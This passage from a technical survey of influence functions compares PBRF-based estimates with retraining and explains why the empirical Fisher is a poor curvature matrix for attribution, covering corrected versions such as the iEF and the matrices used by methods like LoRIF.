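The gradient is −0.375 (1, 1), and with λ = 0.1 the damped curvature along it is 0.6. For ε = 0.1, the influence formula therefore moves each parameter by 0.1 × (−0.375 / 0.6) = −0.0625, to 0.4375.

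To find the exact answer, we can set a = b = t. The derivative of the objective is then zero when 1.8t³ − 0.1t − 0.1 = 0, which gives t ≈ 0.430. The formula predicts that the example's loss rises by 0.047, and under the exact PBRF it rises by 0.051.

Retraining on the real loss gives a very different answer. With the same downweighting and proximity penalty, both parameters rise to about 0.973, and the example's loss falls from 0.281 to 0.001. Nearly all of this change comes from further training, since the parameters would rise to about 0.975 without downweighting. The downweighting accounts for a difference of only −0.003.

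In the toy network, the formula can return a number even when the PBRF has no minimum. At ε = 1, which is full removal when N = 1, the objective reduces to 0.75(ab − 0.25) plus the proximity penalty. If a rises by s and b falls by s, the objective equals −0.75s² + 0.1s², which decreases without bound as s grows. In a large dataset, the divergences on the other examples normally prevent this, but Choi and colleagues note that the derivation does not guarantee a unique minimum at finite removal weights.

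### Five differences between an estimate and retraining

Bae and colleagues measured how much each difference contributes by changing one thing at a time, starting with retraining from scratch and ending with the influence estimate:

- **Warm-start gap.** Retraining begins from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones.
- **Proximity gap.** The objective gains the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².
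- **Non-convergence gap.** The Bregman divergence replaces the training loss, which gives the PBRF.
- **Linearization error.** The quadratic objective replaces the PBRF objective.
- **Solver error.** LiSSA replaces an accurate minimisation of the quadratic.

They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. At each change they recorded the average distance between the outputs of the two resulting networks on the training set. These are the results for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) on four datasets and for a small Transformer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text:

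| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, Energy | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

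For the MLPs, the PBRF and the influence estimate give nearly the same network, and almost all of the disagreement with retraining comes from the steps before the PBRF. This is less true of the Transformer, whose linearization error is about a sixth of its proximity gap. Its training also stopped after only 10 epochs, which helps to explain its large non-convergence gap. The size of each gap depends on the order of the changes, so the table gives only one possible way to divide the total.

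The warm-start gap cannot explain the earlier results for deep networks, because Basu and colleagues already retrained from the trained parameters. In a separate check, they found similar correlations when they retrained from scratch. Further training and damping are more likely causes, and their ImageNet check points to further training.

Bae and colleagues then varied the set-up for an MLP on a tenth of MNIST. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and wider layers reduced the linearization error, as expected if wide networks are nearly linear in their parameters. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearization error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth.

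### Agreement with the PBRF and with retraining

Distances between outputs don't show whether the estimates distinguish influential examples from unimportant ones. For this, Bae and colleagues compared the predicted change in test loss with the actual change for each removed example. They did so with both G and H in the influence formula. The Pearson correlations for the MLPs were:

| Compared with | Matrix | Concrete | Energy | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
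|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | G | −0.11 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Retraining from scratch | H | −0.14 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Retraining from trained parameters | G | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Retraining from trained parameters | H | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Two-stage retraining | H | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| PBRF | G | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| PBRF | H | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

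Two-stage retraining continues training from θˢ twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and takes the difference between the results. This removes most of the effect of training for longer.

With only 20 removed examples, a true correlation of zero can easily be measured as 0.2 or −0.2, so the rows for ordinary retraining are consistent with no relationship. The correlations with the PBRF are far too high to be due to chance.

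For convolutional networks on MNIST, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 for ResNet-20 to 0.99 for AlexNet. LeNet had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 but a Spearman correlation of 0.52, so a few removals with large effects may account for most of the agreement. Bae and colleagues give no correlation for the Transformer, which had by far the largest linearization error.

Choi and colleagues ran a larger test on groups of examples. They removed 100 random groups from the training data of each of three models, computed the PBRF for every group, and recorded the loss on 100 test examples. The standard estimate for a group, the sum of its members' estimates, ranked the groups accurately but predicted the size of the changes less accurately. The error tended to be larger when the members' individual influences on the test example varied more.

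The error arises partly because the formula treats the loss on the removed examples as linear, even though removing them also removes their curvature. Choi and colleagues include that curvature in the quadratic objective, much as a Newton step does for ordinary retraining. In the toy network, this correction lowers the damped curvature from 0.6 to 0.55 and moves the estimate from 0.4375 to 0.432, close to the exact 0.430.

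In their simplest version, the correction only rescales the standard estimate for the group. The median R², which also penalises predictions of the wrong size, was then:

- 0.891 for a logistic regression with 30% of the data removed
- 0.993 for an MLP with 10% removed
- 0.965 for a ResNet with 1% removed

Splitting each group into two clusters with separately fitted weights raised these values to 0.945, 0.995 and 0.975. The PBRF is therefore predictable even when whole groups are removed, but the plain formula is not the best predictor.

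### Does the PBRF favour the GGN matrix by construction?

G is the exact second derivative of the PBRF's first term, so an estimate with G should match the PBRF. Comparing them checks how well the formula extrapolates from ε = 0 to ε = 1/N. It cannot show that G is better than H for predicting retraining.

However, the construction explains only a small part of the high correlations. H is not the PBRF's second derivative, yet its Pearson correlations with the PBRF are nearly as high as those of G. The Spearman correlations are higher for G, at 0.91 to 0.94, than for H, at 0.71 to 0.88. Both sets are much higher than any correlation with ordinary retraining, so the choice of target mattered far more than the choice of matrix.

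Two-stage retraining provides even better evidence because it uses the real training loss, without a Bregman divergence or G. It raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.92 on Energy and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST. This supports the claim that further training hides the effect of removing an example, and the support does not depend on the PBRF.

The name "non-convergence gap" is misleading because the gap can remain after training converges. To second order around θˢ, the average divergence equals the change in the training loss minus a linear term, ∇C(θˢ)ᵀδ, and a quadratic term, ½ δᵀRδ. Subtracting the linear term removes the pull of further training, but subtracting the quadratic term also removes real curvature of the training loss, even at a minimum.

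For example, in the one-parameter model with outputs θ and θ², H is 3 and G is 2.5 at the minimum. The gradient for the first training example is −1. If we downweight that example slightly and retrain, θ changes at a rate of −1/3. With negligible damping, the PBRF changes at a rate of −1/2.5 = −0.4. The rates differ because preserving the trained model's predictions is not the same as fitting the labels. Neither a training problem nor a second minimum explains the difference, since training worked correctly and the loss has only one minimum.

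Each value of the damping term λ defines a different PBRF, so a good match at one value is not evidence that the influence estimate matches the PBRF at another value or the result of retraining. If λ is much larger than the curvature, both the PBRF and the influence formula give a parameter change of about (ε/λ) g_m, so they agree almost automatically.

### Edges in a graph

The same difficulty arises when researchers adapt the PBRF to new problems and use it as the reference for their own method. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of adding or deleting an edge in a graph. A graph neural network classifies each node, such as a scientific paper, partly by passing information along edges, such as citations.

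An edge is not a training example with its own loss, so there is no L_m to downweight. Heo and colleagues replace that term with the difference between the training loss on the original graph and the training loss on the edited one. The objective then favours parameters that do badly on the original graph and well on the edited graph, while the other two terms keep the predictions on the original graph and the weights close to their trained values. The first-order change in the parameters is

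(1/N) (G + λI)⁻¹ Σ_v (∇L_v on the original graph − ∇L_v on the edited graph)

where v runs over the training nodes. An edit also changes the network's outputs directly, even with fixed parameters, because information now travels along different paths. They therefore add a second term, the derivative of the quantity of interest with respect to the edge's weight. The two terms were similar in size and only weakly correlated, so neither could stand in for the other.

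On a citation graph, the predictions of Heo and colleagues had correlations of up to 0.95 with the changes given by the edge version of the PBRF. An earlier method for graphs, GIF, scored 0.09 and 0.14 on two measures of how information spreads through the network, but Heo and colleagues compared its predictions with retraining from the original initialisation. The results therefore don't show which method predicts retraining better.

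A second experiment is fairer because it trains networks on the edited graphs. When Heo and colleagues chose edits that their method predicted would lower the validation loss, test accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1% on one citation graph, from 69.3% to 69.6% on another and from 75.6% to 76.4% on a third. Edits chosen with GIF brought no improvement. The first gain is about twice the variation between runs on that graph (0.5 percentage points), but the other two are smaller than the variation on theirs (0.7 and 1.3 points). The term for the changed paths may also account for some of the improvement.

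### Is this the question that users are asking?

What a model would have been like without certain data is a question about retraining. The PBRF keeps the trained model's predictions as its reference, including any the model learned from that data, so it is better suited to asking which examples support the current model's prediction.

Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of influence functions don't depend on exact retraining, and they test one such use, finding mislabeled examples. They gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small version of MNIST, trained an MLP, and ranked the images by self-influence, which is roughly an example's influence on its own loss. The top 20% of images by PBRF score included more than 80% of the corrupted ones, and influence functions did similarly well.

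This shows that the PBRF is useful for finding wrong labels, but it is a weak test of whether the PBRF is the right target. The only baseline was checking images at random. A mislabelled image usually has a large gradient g, so gᵀM⁻¹g is likely to be large for many positive definite matrices M. A ranking by the loss alone might also have worked.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead defend the original question. In their paper on distributional attribution, they treat a training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and the task is to predict how removing an example changes that distribution. They call leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy", because we can learn little about a small shift between two distributions from a single run of each.

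Removing a training point can also change how much predictions vary between training runs, even if their mean moves little. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal moved the average prediction most. Removing a neighbouring point moved the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Because the LDS averages over runs, a method would score higher for finding the first point but not the second.

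They also explain why the influence formula could predict such shifts without a convex loss. Let rₜ be the derivative of the parameters after t training steps with respect to ε. For gradient descent on the full dataset with step size η, differentiating the update gives

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + η (g_m − H rₜ)

where g_m and H are taken at the current parameters. If the parameters settle at a minimum, r settles where H r = g_m, which is the influence formula. A direction with negative curvature makes r grow without limit, as it does in LiSSA. In a flat direction, r keeps whatever it accumulated earlier in training, so the formula misses that part.

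Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this result for stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps. Their proof assumes that training converges to a local minimum quickly enough, that the nonzero eigenvalues of H there are not arbitrarily small, and that g_m has no component in the flat directions. On the Concrete dataset, after enough training, the predictions from influence functions correlated at about 0.9 with those from differentiating through the whole training run. The query gradient had almost no component in the flat directions, so the missing part had little effect.

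The theorem concerns the undamped Hessian at a minimum. It supports an estimate with G only if R and the damping make little difference in the directions that matter to the estimate. The PBRF result holds for G at nearly any parameters, but it does not connect the estimate to retraining. For a network that fits its training data closely, R may be small enough for both results to apply to the same estimate. R is not guaranteed to be that small for a language model that finishes training with a substantial loss.

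The two accounts also predict different correlations with retraining as we average over more training runs. If noise is the main cause of the poor correlations, the correlation should keep rising. If the estimates follow the PBRF, it should level off well below 1. Bae and colleagues retrained only once for each removed example, so we cannot use their results to distinguish the two explanations. The answer affects which matrix we should choose. G is correct by definition if we compare the estimates with the PBRF, but H or another matrix may do better if we compare them with retraining, as Hong and colleagues do.

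## What is wrong with the empirical Fisher as a measure of curvature?

The empirical Fisher (EF) is the average outer product of the training gradients, computed with the labels in the training data:

EF = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀuᵢuᵢᵀ Jᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the parameters, and uᵢ is the gradient of the same loss with respect to the model's outputs. The GGN matrix G has the same form, with the output Hessian Aᵢ in place of uᵢuᵢᵀ. Aᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves as the outputs change, while uᵢuᵢᵀ measures how wrong the prediction is. During training, one can grow while the other shrinks.

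They do so in the toy network abx, with its single training example x = 1, y = 1. At a = b = 0.5 the gradient is −0.375 (1, 1), so the EF has one nonzero eigenvalue, 0.281, along (1, 1). (The loss is also 0.281 there, by coincidence.) As a and b approach 1, the curvatures along (1, 1) are:

| a = b | Loss | H | G | EF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.281 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.281 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 0.058 |
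| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 1.94 | 1.96 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The EF is zero at a perfect fit, where the true curvature is 2.

### One name for two matrices

Some statisticians call F itself the "empirical Fisher" because it uses the training inputs, while machine learning researchers use that name for the matrix with observed labels. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) tries to avoid this confusion by using three names: "true" for an average over the true distribution of inputs, "expected empirical" for F, and "observed empirical" for the EF.

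Some papers call the EF simply "the Fisher". Kunstner and colleagues found that other programmers had reimplemented K-FAC with the EF, although K-FAC's inventors used sampled labels. You therefore can't tell from a method's name alone which matrix its code computes.

The EF uses the observed labels instead of labels sampled from the model, so it is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher F, although both names suggest that it is. If a binary classifier gives the observed label a probability of 0.9, the squared logit gradient averages to the correct 0.09 over sampled labels, but it is always 0.01 for the observed label. Adding more training examples doesn't solve this in general, because their labels don't come from the model either.

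*Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, justifies the empirical Fisher by replacing the model's predicted distribution with a point mass on the observed label. It calls this logical because the correct label matters most for the loss. But the gradients still come from the model's real predictions. If the model put all its probability on the observed label, the gradient and the Fisher would both be zero. The substitution gives 0.01, which is not the Fisher of either the real model or this hypothetical one.

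### A Gauss-Newton matrix with the boundary in the wrong place

One argument for the EF is that it is itself a GGN matrix, with the boundary between network and loss at pᵢ, the probability of the observed label. This is formally true, because the second derivative of −log p equals the square of its first derivative. The full Hessian is then

H = EF − (1/N) Σᵢ ∇²pᵢ / pᵢ

Kunstner and colleagues accept that the empirical Fisher can be written as a Gauss-Newton matrix, but they reject the conclusion that it therefore approximates the Hessian. The usual argument for a Gauss-Newton matrix is that the term it drops from the Hessian contains a factor that vanishes as the fit improves. For the empirical Fisher, that factor is 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the observed label of example i. A classifier's probabilities are at most 1, so this factor never falls below 1, however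 good the fit.

When the binary classifier assigns probability 0.99 to the observed label, the true curvature with respect to the logit is 0.0099, but the empirical Fisher gives only 0.0001.

They propose tightening the definition of a GGN matrix to require that the gradient of the outer function can reach zero. The usual splits for squared error and softmax cross-entropy meet this condition, if we count the limit of infinite logits for cross-entropy, but the split that produces the EF does not.

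As the model's fit improves under squared error, the empirical Fisher approaches zero, while the Hessian generally doesn't. Under cross-entropy, the Hessian can approach zero too, but the empirical Fisher does so faster. If the model gives the observed label a probability of 1 − q, with q small, the curvature of the loss in the logit is about q, while the empirical Fisher's estimate of it is q².

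### Agreement at a minimum

A second argument is that the EF approaches F once the model fits the data well. This holds if some parameters reproduce the true distribution of labels given inputs and training finds them. The observed labels are then in effect draws from the model, and with enough data the EF, F and H all converge to the same matrix.

Kunstner and colleagues stress that a model "fits well" in this sense only if it is correct, and that a low loss is not enough. They tested this with logistic regression on 1,000 points from two Gaussian classes. Logistic regression is the correct model if both classes have the same covariance, and in that case the EF at the minimum closely matched F. When the classes had different spreads or opposite correlations, the EF had the wrong size and shape. Yet accuracy was at least 85% in these cases, compared with 73% for the correct model, so high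 accuracy does not guarantee that the EF is close to F.

The test was repeated with linear regression, where the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian exactly. The model assumes noise of variance 1, but in one version the true variance was 2. The average squared error is then about 2 for every input, so the empirical Fisher is about twice the Fisher. Influence estimates computed with the empirical Fisher are therefore about half as large, but their ranking doesn't change.

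In the other version, the true relationship was y = x + ½x² plus noise, with x drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the model was a straight line. The errors are larger far from x = 0, where the slope has the most effect on the prediction. For a large sample, F gives a curvature of 1 for both the intercept and the slope. The EF gives 1.5 for the intercept and 3.5 for the slope, so it shrinks the slope's contribution to an influence estimate more than twice as much as the intercept's, which can change the ranking.

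The EF's scale problem is more general, because the EF does not grow in proportion to the loss. If we double the loss, the predicted change in the query loss should also double. With H it does, because both gradients and H double. The EF quadruples, which cancels the doubling of the two gradients, so the undamped estimate stays the same. The EF can have the right scale only if the loss is a log-likelihood with the right noise level.

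Large networks can represent the true distribution, but they usually have too little training data for their capacity. They often fit the training labels almost perfectly, which makes the individual gradients and the EF nearly zero. Kunstner and colleagues conclude that practical models rarely meet both conditions, since simple ones are misspecified and flexible ones overfit.

*On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) goes further and argues that the approximation holds only if the gradient of every training example is zero. A softmax classifier reaches this only with infinite weights, so the paper calls the approximation invalid for any solution with finite weights. This requirement is too strict, because the two matrices can agree on average even when they disagree on individual examples.

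### Steps taken with the empirical Fisher

Kunstner and colleagues also compared the two matrices in optimisation, multiplying the training gradient by the inverse of F or the EF at each step. They trained linear models on two classification and five regression datasets, and chose the step size and damping that gave the lowest loss after 100 steps.

The EF did well on the a1a classification dataset. On the breast cancer classification dataset, its steps had roughly the right direction but a poor length. On the Boston housing data, some of its steps pointed almost opposite to those computed with F. All runs started with the parameters at zero, which favours the EF in classification because every predicted probability is then 0.5, making the EF equal to F.

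Across the seven datasets, the best step sizes ranged from about 0.2 to 1.8 for F and from about 0.04 to 2,400 for the EF. Far from a minimum, the gradients are large and the EF grows with their square, so the steps become tiny. In a separate test on the Boston data, runs that started near the minimum behaved almost the same with either matrix.

These experiments matter less for influence functions than the tests at the minimum, because influence estimates use trained parameters. They matter more for a network whose training stopped early. Either way, an influence estimate has no step size to tune to correct the scale.

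### How the empirical Fisher reweights examples

Influence estimates depend on how much each training example contributes to the matrix. In two-class logistic regression, let p be the probability that the model gives to the observed label. The example contributes xxᵀ to both matrices, with weight p(1 − p) in F and (1 − p)² in the EF:

| Probability of the observed label | Weight in F | Weight in the EF | EF relative to F |
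|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 99 times too small |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 times too small |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | equal |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 9 times too large |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 99 times too large |

The same weights apply to a neural network with one logit if we replace x with the gradient of the logit.

The Fisher gives the same weight to a confident correct prediction and an equally confident wrong one, because the curvature of the loss doesn't depend on the label. At 99% confidence, the empirical Fisher gives the wrong one 9,801 times as much weight, so a few mislabelled examples can dominate it. The directions of their gradients then appear to have high curvature, and the inverse shrinks every influence estimate that depends on those directions.

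These errors cancel if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, if the model gives one class a probability of 0.99 on 1,000 examples with the same input, and 990 of them have that label, their total weight in F is 1,000 × 0.0099 = 9.9. Their total weight in the EF is also 990 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.9801 = 9.9, but almost all of it comes from the ten examples with other labels.

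More generally, suppose the model gives class 1 a probability π, and a fraction ρ of the examples with that input belong to class 1. The average EF weight is

ρ(1 − π)² + (1 − ρ)π² = π(1 − π) + (ρ − π)(1 − 2π)

The first term is the weight in F, and the second is zero if ρ = π. If the model is overconfident, with π = 0.9 and ρ = 0.7, the EF weight is 0.25, while the weight in F is 0.09. If the model has memorised its training labels, so that ρ = 1, and π is still 0.9, the EF weight is 0.01.

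This condition has to hold on the training data, where the labels come from, so good calibration on new data doesn't help. It also has to hold separately for each kind of input. If the gradients of the ten exceptions point in a different direction in parameter space from those of the other 990 examples, the EF is 99 times too large in the exceptions' direction and 99 times too small in the others', even though the totals match.

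*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) also warns that the matrices can differ significantly when a model is poorly calibrated or early in training. A language model that sees each text only a few times may be much better calibrated on its training data than a classifier that has memorised its labels. This could help explain why *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how small language models learn grammar, obtained nearly the same ranking with both matrices.

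In language models, the cross terms between token positions in the outer product of a whole text's gradient are also a problem. They average to zero when labels are sampled from the model, but with observed tokens they do so only if the gradients at different positions have no consistent direction. If the model is systematically underconfident, the gradients do have a consistent direction, and the cross terms can accumulate over a long text.

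### Why self-influence saturates

With little damping, the EF can make every training example look equally important to itself. Suppose the training gradients are orthogonal to each other. Each gradient g_m is then an eigenvector of the EF, with eigenvalue ‖g_m‖²/N. The estimated effect of removing the example on its own loss is

(1/N) g_mᵀ(EF + λI)⁻¹ g_m = ‖g_m‖² / (‖g_m‖² + Nλ)

As λ approaches zero, this tends to 1 for every example with a nonzero gradient. The gradient appears twice in the numerator and twice in the matrix, so its size cancels.

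For a binary classifier with orthogonal logit gradients, the undamped estimate with F is (1 − p)/p, which is 0.01 for an example that the model fits with probability 0.99 and 99 for a mislabelled example with p = 0.01. With the EF, both estimates are 1. If λ is positive and the gradients are exactly orthogonal, the ranking is preserved because the estimate still rises with the gradient's length. But the gaps between estimates become so small that numerical errors or slight overlaps between gradients can change the order.

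The toy network has only one training gradient, so the formula applies exactly. With λ = 0.001, the self-influence computed with the EF is 0.996 at a = b = 0.5 and 0.983 at a = b = 0.9, although the loss falls from 0.281 to 0.018. With G, the self-influence falls from 0.561 to 0.036.

Orthogonality makes the algebra easy but isn't necessary. The same limit holds as λ approaches zero whenever the training gradients are linearly independent, which is common when there are many more parameters than examples. In *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) derive the equivalent result for optimisation, which is that a lightly damped EF step lowers the loss on every example in the batch by about the same amount, however well the model already fits it. To do this, the step has to move further along the gradients of well-fitted examples,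 because those gradients are short.

Influence on other queries has a similar bias. Suppose the logit gradients are independent and the query gradient is a weighted sum of them, with weight b on example m. Without damping, the size of example m's estimated influence is |b|/p with F and |b|/(1 − p) with the EF. For p = 0.99 these are 1.01|b| and 100|b|, and for p = 0.01 the two values are swapped. So when gradients are independent and damping is negligible, the EF gives more influence to examples the model has learned best, while F gives more to those it gets wrong.

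Damping weakens this effect, but it also removes the EF's information about directions. The EF's eigenvalues shrink quickly as the fit improves, so a λ that is small relative to the eigenvalues of G may be far larger than all those of the EF. The estimate is then close to a plain dot product of gradients.

### Convenience, low rank and gradient noise

People usually defend the empirical Fisher as convenient, since software computes gradients for the observed labels anyway. Kunstner and colleagues answer that using one sampled label per example takes the same amount of computation. Wu and colleagues disagree, because a sampled label requires an additional backward pass, which they say nearly doubles the method's computation.

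The two claims concern different situations. An optimiser has already computed the gradient for the observed label, so a sampled label adds work at every training step. An influence method normally estimates its curvature matrix separately, after training, and needs one backward pass per example with either kind of label. Sampling does add work if the method would otherwise reuse the gradients from its attribution scores, but the increase may be small. If such a method estimates the curvature from 10,000 examples and scores a million, sampling adds about 1% to the number of backward passes.

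Saving computation is therefore a poor reason to use the EF in influence functions, but using a single sampled label adds noise. When p = 0.99, the sampled label is the observed one 99% of the time, and the example then has the same weight as in the EF. The correct average depends on the remaining 1% of draws, which have a weight of 0.9801. Enough examples with similar gradients will average out this noise. Wu and colleagues expect the sampled version to have much the same problem as the EF when there are few examples and little damping. Exact products with G avoid this problem.

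The EF is also positive semidefinite for any loss, and its rank is at most N, the number of examples used. We therefore only have to invert an N by N Gram matrix, compared with an NK by NK one for G.

Low rank is less of an advantage when it comes from using very few examples. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) estimated the EF of a vision-language model over about 600 million parameters from 32 examples. The examples' gradients were nearly orthogonal, and their span contained only a small share of the test gradient. Multiplying the test gradient by the damped inverse EF hardly changed its direction (the alignment between the vectors before and after was 0.987). Doubling the number of examples increased the share in the span only about 1.3-fold. Sampling one label per example would have given a matrix of equally low rank, so this result is evidence against small samples more than against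 observed labels.

A more interesting defence reinterprets the matrix. For any parameters,

EF = Cov(g) + ∇C ∇Cᵀ

where Cov(g) is the covariance of the individual training gradients and ∇C is their average. At a minimum the average is zero, so the EF is exactly the covariance. An optimiser that trains on random examples can use this information to take smaller steps in directions where the gradient is noisy. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that this may explain why methods based on the EF work in practice, and call its name possibly a "fateful historical misnomer". Dangel and colleagues still consider the explanation partly an open question.

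The Adam optimiser's success is weak evidence for the EF because Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, whereas the influence formula would need the EF itself. The square root also avoids the inverse scaling that makes EF steps hard to tune.

The noise explanation doesn't apply to influence functions, because they involve no random steps. In the influence formula, the gradient g_m already describes how strongly example m pulls on the parameters. The matrix has to describe the curvature of the rest of the training loss, which limits how far the parameters move. The covariance of the gradients describes how much the gradients differ between examples, and it equals the curvature only under the conditions above.

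### Corrected versions

The improved empirical Fisher (iEF) of Wu and colleagues keeps the observed labels but divides each training gradient by the length of its output gradient:

iEF = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ / ‖uᵢ‖²

Software already computes uᵢ during backpropagation, so the correction adds almost no computation. It removes the size of the error and keeps only its direction. For a network with one output, this leaves the average of JᵢᵀJᵢ, so with squared error the iEF equals F exactly. In the toy network at a = b = 0.5, dividing 0.281 by the squared error of 0.5625 gives 0.5, the eigenvalue of G.

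In a binary classifier, the iEF gives every example a weight of 1 instead of p(1 − p). It no longer gives mislabelled examples more weight than well-fitted ones, but it gives confident predictions too much weight compared with F. Relative to an example with p = 0.5, one with p = 0.99 gets about 25 times as much weight as it does in F. With orthogonal gradients and no damping, self-influence becomes (1 − p)², which again ranks mislabelled examples above well-fitted ones. With several classes, each example contributes only one direction to the iEF, while F includes directions for all the labels to which the model assigns appreciable probability.

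*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) notes that *TRAK*, for binary classifiers, also uses outer products of output gradients instead of loss gradients. The paper relates this matrix to the EF through a temperature that rescales the logits after training. At a very high temperature, every probability is close to 0.5, so all examples have nearly the same weight in the EF too. At the model's ordinary temperature, the two matrices can differ considerably.

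To test the iEF, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model and an image classifier on 15 combinations of task and method, training only a small share of the parameters. At the end of each epoch, they computed steps from random batches of 160 examples with almost no damping, and measured how close each step was to the one from the exact F. For most of training, the iEF came closest, followed by the estimate of F from one sampled label per example, and then the EF. In most cases the EF was worse than the plain gradient.

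Training with each matrix produced the same order. These are the average test scores:

| Task and fine-tuning method | Plain gradient | EF | One sampled label | iEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, prompt tuning | 67.4 | 48.1 | 69.7 | 79.3 |
| Language tasks, LoRA | 77.3 | 63.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Image classification, LoRA | 91.3 | 31.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

The table shows the EF at its weakest, because saturation is worst with small batches and almost no damping. With well-chosen damping, the EF could beat the plain gradient, and the sampled version came close to the iEF. But the best damping varied greatly between tasks and stages of training, while the iEF worked well with any value near zero.

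The same rescaling can be applied to K-FAC, where it changes only the factor built from backpropagated gradients. In preliminary tests on three tasks, the rescaled K-FAC approximated the exact step much better than the sampled or empirical version for most of training. All these experiments measure optimisation steps, which combine the gradients of a whole batch. An influence estimate uses the gradient of a single example, so a matrix that gives better steps need not give better attributions.

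## Which matrix do current attribution methods really invert?

The name that a paper gives its matrix often doesn't settle which matrix the code inverts. Researchers call the same average of gradient outer products a Gauss-Newton matrix in one paper, an empirical Fisher in another and simply the Fisher in a third. It is safer to look at what goes into the matrix. The usual substitutes for the Hessian all have the form

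(1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Bᵢ Jᵢ

where Jᵢ is the Jacobian for example i and Bᵢ is a small positive semidefinite matrix with one row per network output. The methods differ mainly in Bᵢ, apart from steps such as K-FAC and random projection, which make the matrix smaller.

### Three facts to look for

- **Labels.** The gradients in the matrix can use the observed labels or labels sampled from the model.
- **Differentiated function.** This can be the loss, the logits or a margin. The usual margin is the log-odds of the observed label, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to that label.
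- **Output Hessian.** This may or may not weight each example's contribution.

For a binary classifier with one logit, Bᵢ is a single number. If the model gives the observed label a probability of 0.9, the possibilities are:

| Differentiated function | Labels | Output Hessian | Bᵢ | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Observed | No | 0.01 | EF |
| Loss | Sampled | No | 0.09 on average | F |
| Logit | Not needed | Yes | 0.09 | G |
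| Logit or margin | Not needed | No | 1 | Unweighted JᵀJ |

The unweighted matrix is the GGN matrix of a squared-error loss on the logit, not of the cross-entropy loss that trained the classifier.

Code that samples labels from the softmax just before the backward pass indicates the Fisher. Multiplying by diag(p) − ppᵀ between a Jacobian-vector product and a backward pass gives G. If a method builds its matrix from the same stored gradients it uses to score training examples, those gradients must use the observed labels, because the scores require them.

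### Loss gradients under the name Gauss-Newton

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) present an attribution method for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They replace the Hessian with SᵀS + λI, where each row of S is the gradient of the loss on one of the N training examples. They call this the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, but SᵀS is N times the empirical Fisher, because it uses loss gradients at the observed labels and no output Hessian.

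The name may come from least squares, where the Gauss-Newton matrix is a product of gradients of the prediction errors. SᵀS uses gradients of the losses instead, so it also weights each example by its squared error.

Because SᵀS is a sum and not an average, its damping is also on a different scale. A given λ in this formula has the same effect as λ/N added to the EF, where N is the number of examples. The largest dataset that Li and colleagues use has 3.8 million examples, so the two conventions differ by that factor.

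They give two reasons for replacing the Hessian: it is very large, and it is "typically positive semi-definite", which means it may have no inverse. The second reason understates the problem, since measured Hessians of trained networks usually have negative eigenvalues too. Observed labels are also convenient for LoRIF because it already stores a compressed gradient for every training example and computes the matrix from those gradients.

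LoRIF also inverts only an approximation of SᵀS + λI. For each layer, it keeps the r directions in which the stored gradients are largest and treats the curvature in all other directions as zero. The inverse therefore multiplies a gradient's components in those other directions by 1/λ. With r = 0, the estimate is a plain dot product of gradients.

Li and colleagues credit their formula to five earlier papers, by Teso, Bae, Grosse, Choe, Chang and their colleagues. The credit cannot be right for all five, because Bae and colleagues use G with its output Hessian and Grosse and colleagues use labels from the model. The citation is therefore weak evidence of which matrix Teso and colleagues used in their 2021 paper.

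The evidence is better for LoGra, Choe and colleagues' method, because Li and colleagues use it as their main baseline. They say that LoGra projects each layer's gradients to a lower dimension, stores them, and inverts the same matrix as LoRIF, without the low-rank steps.

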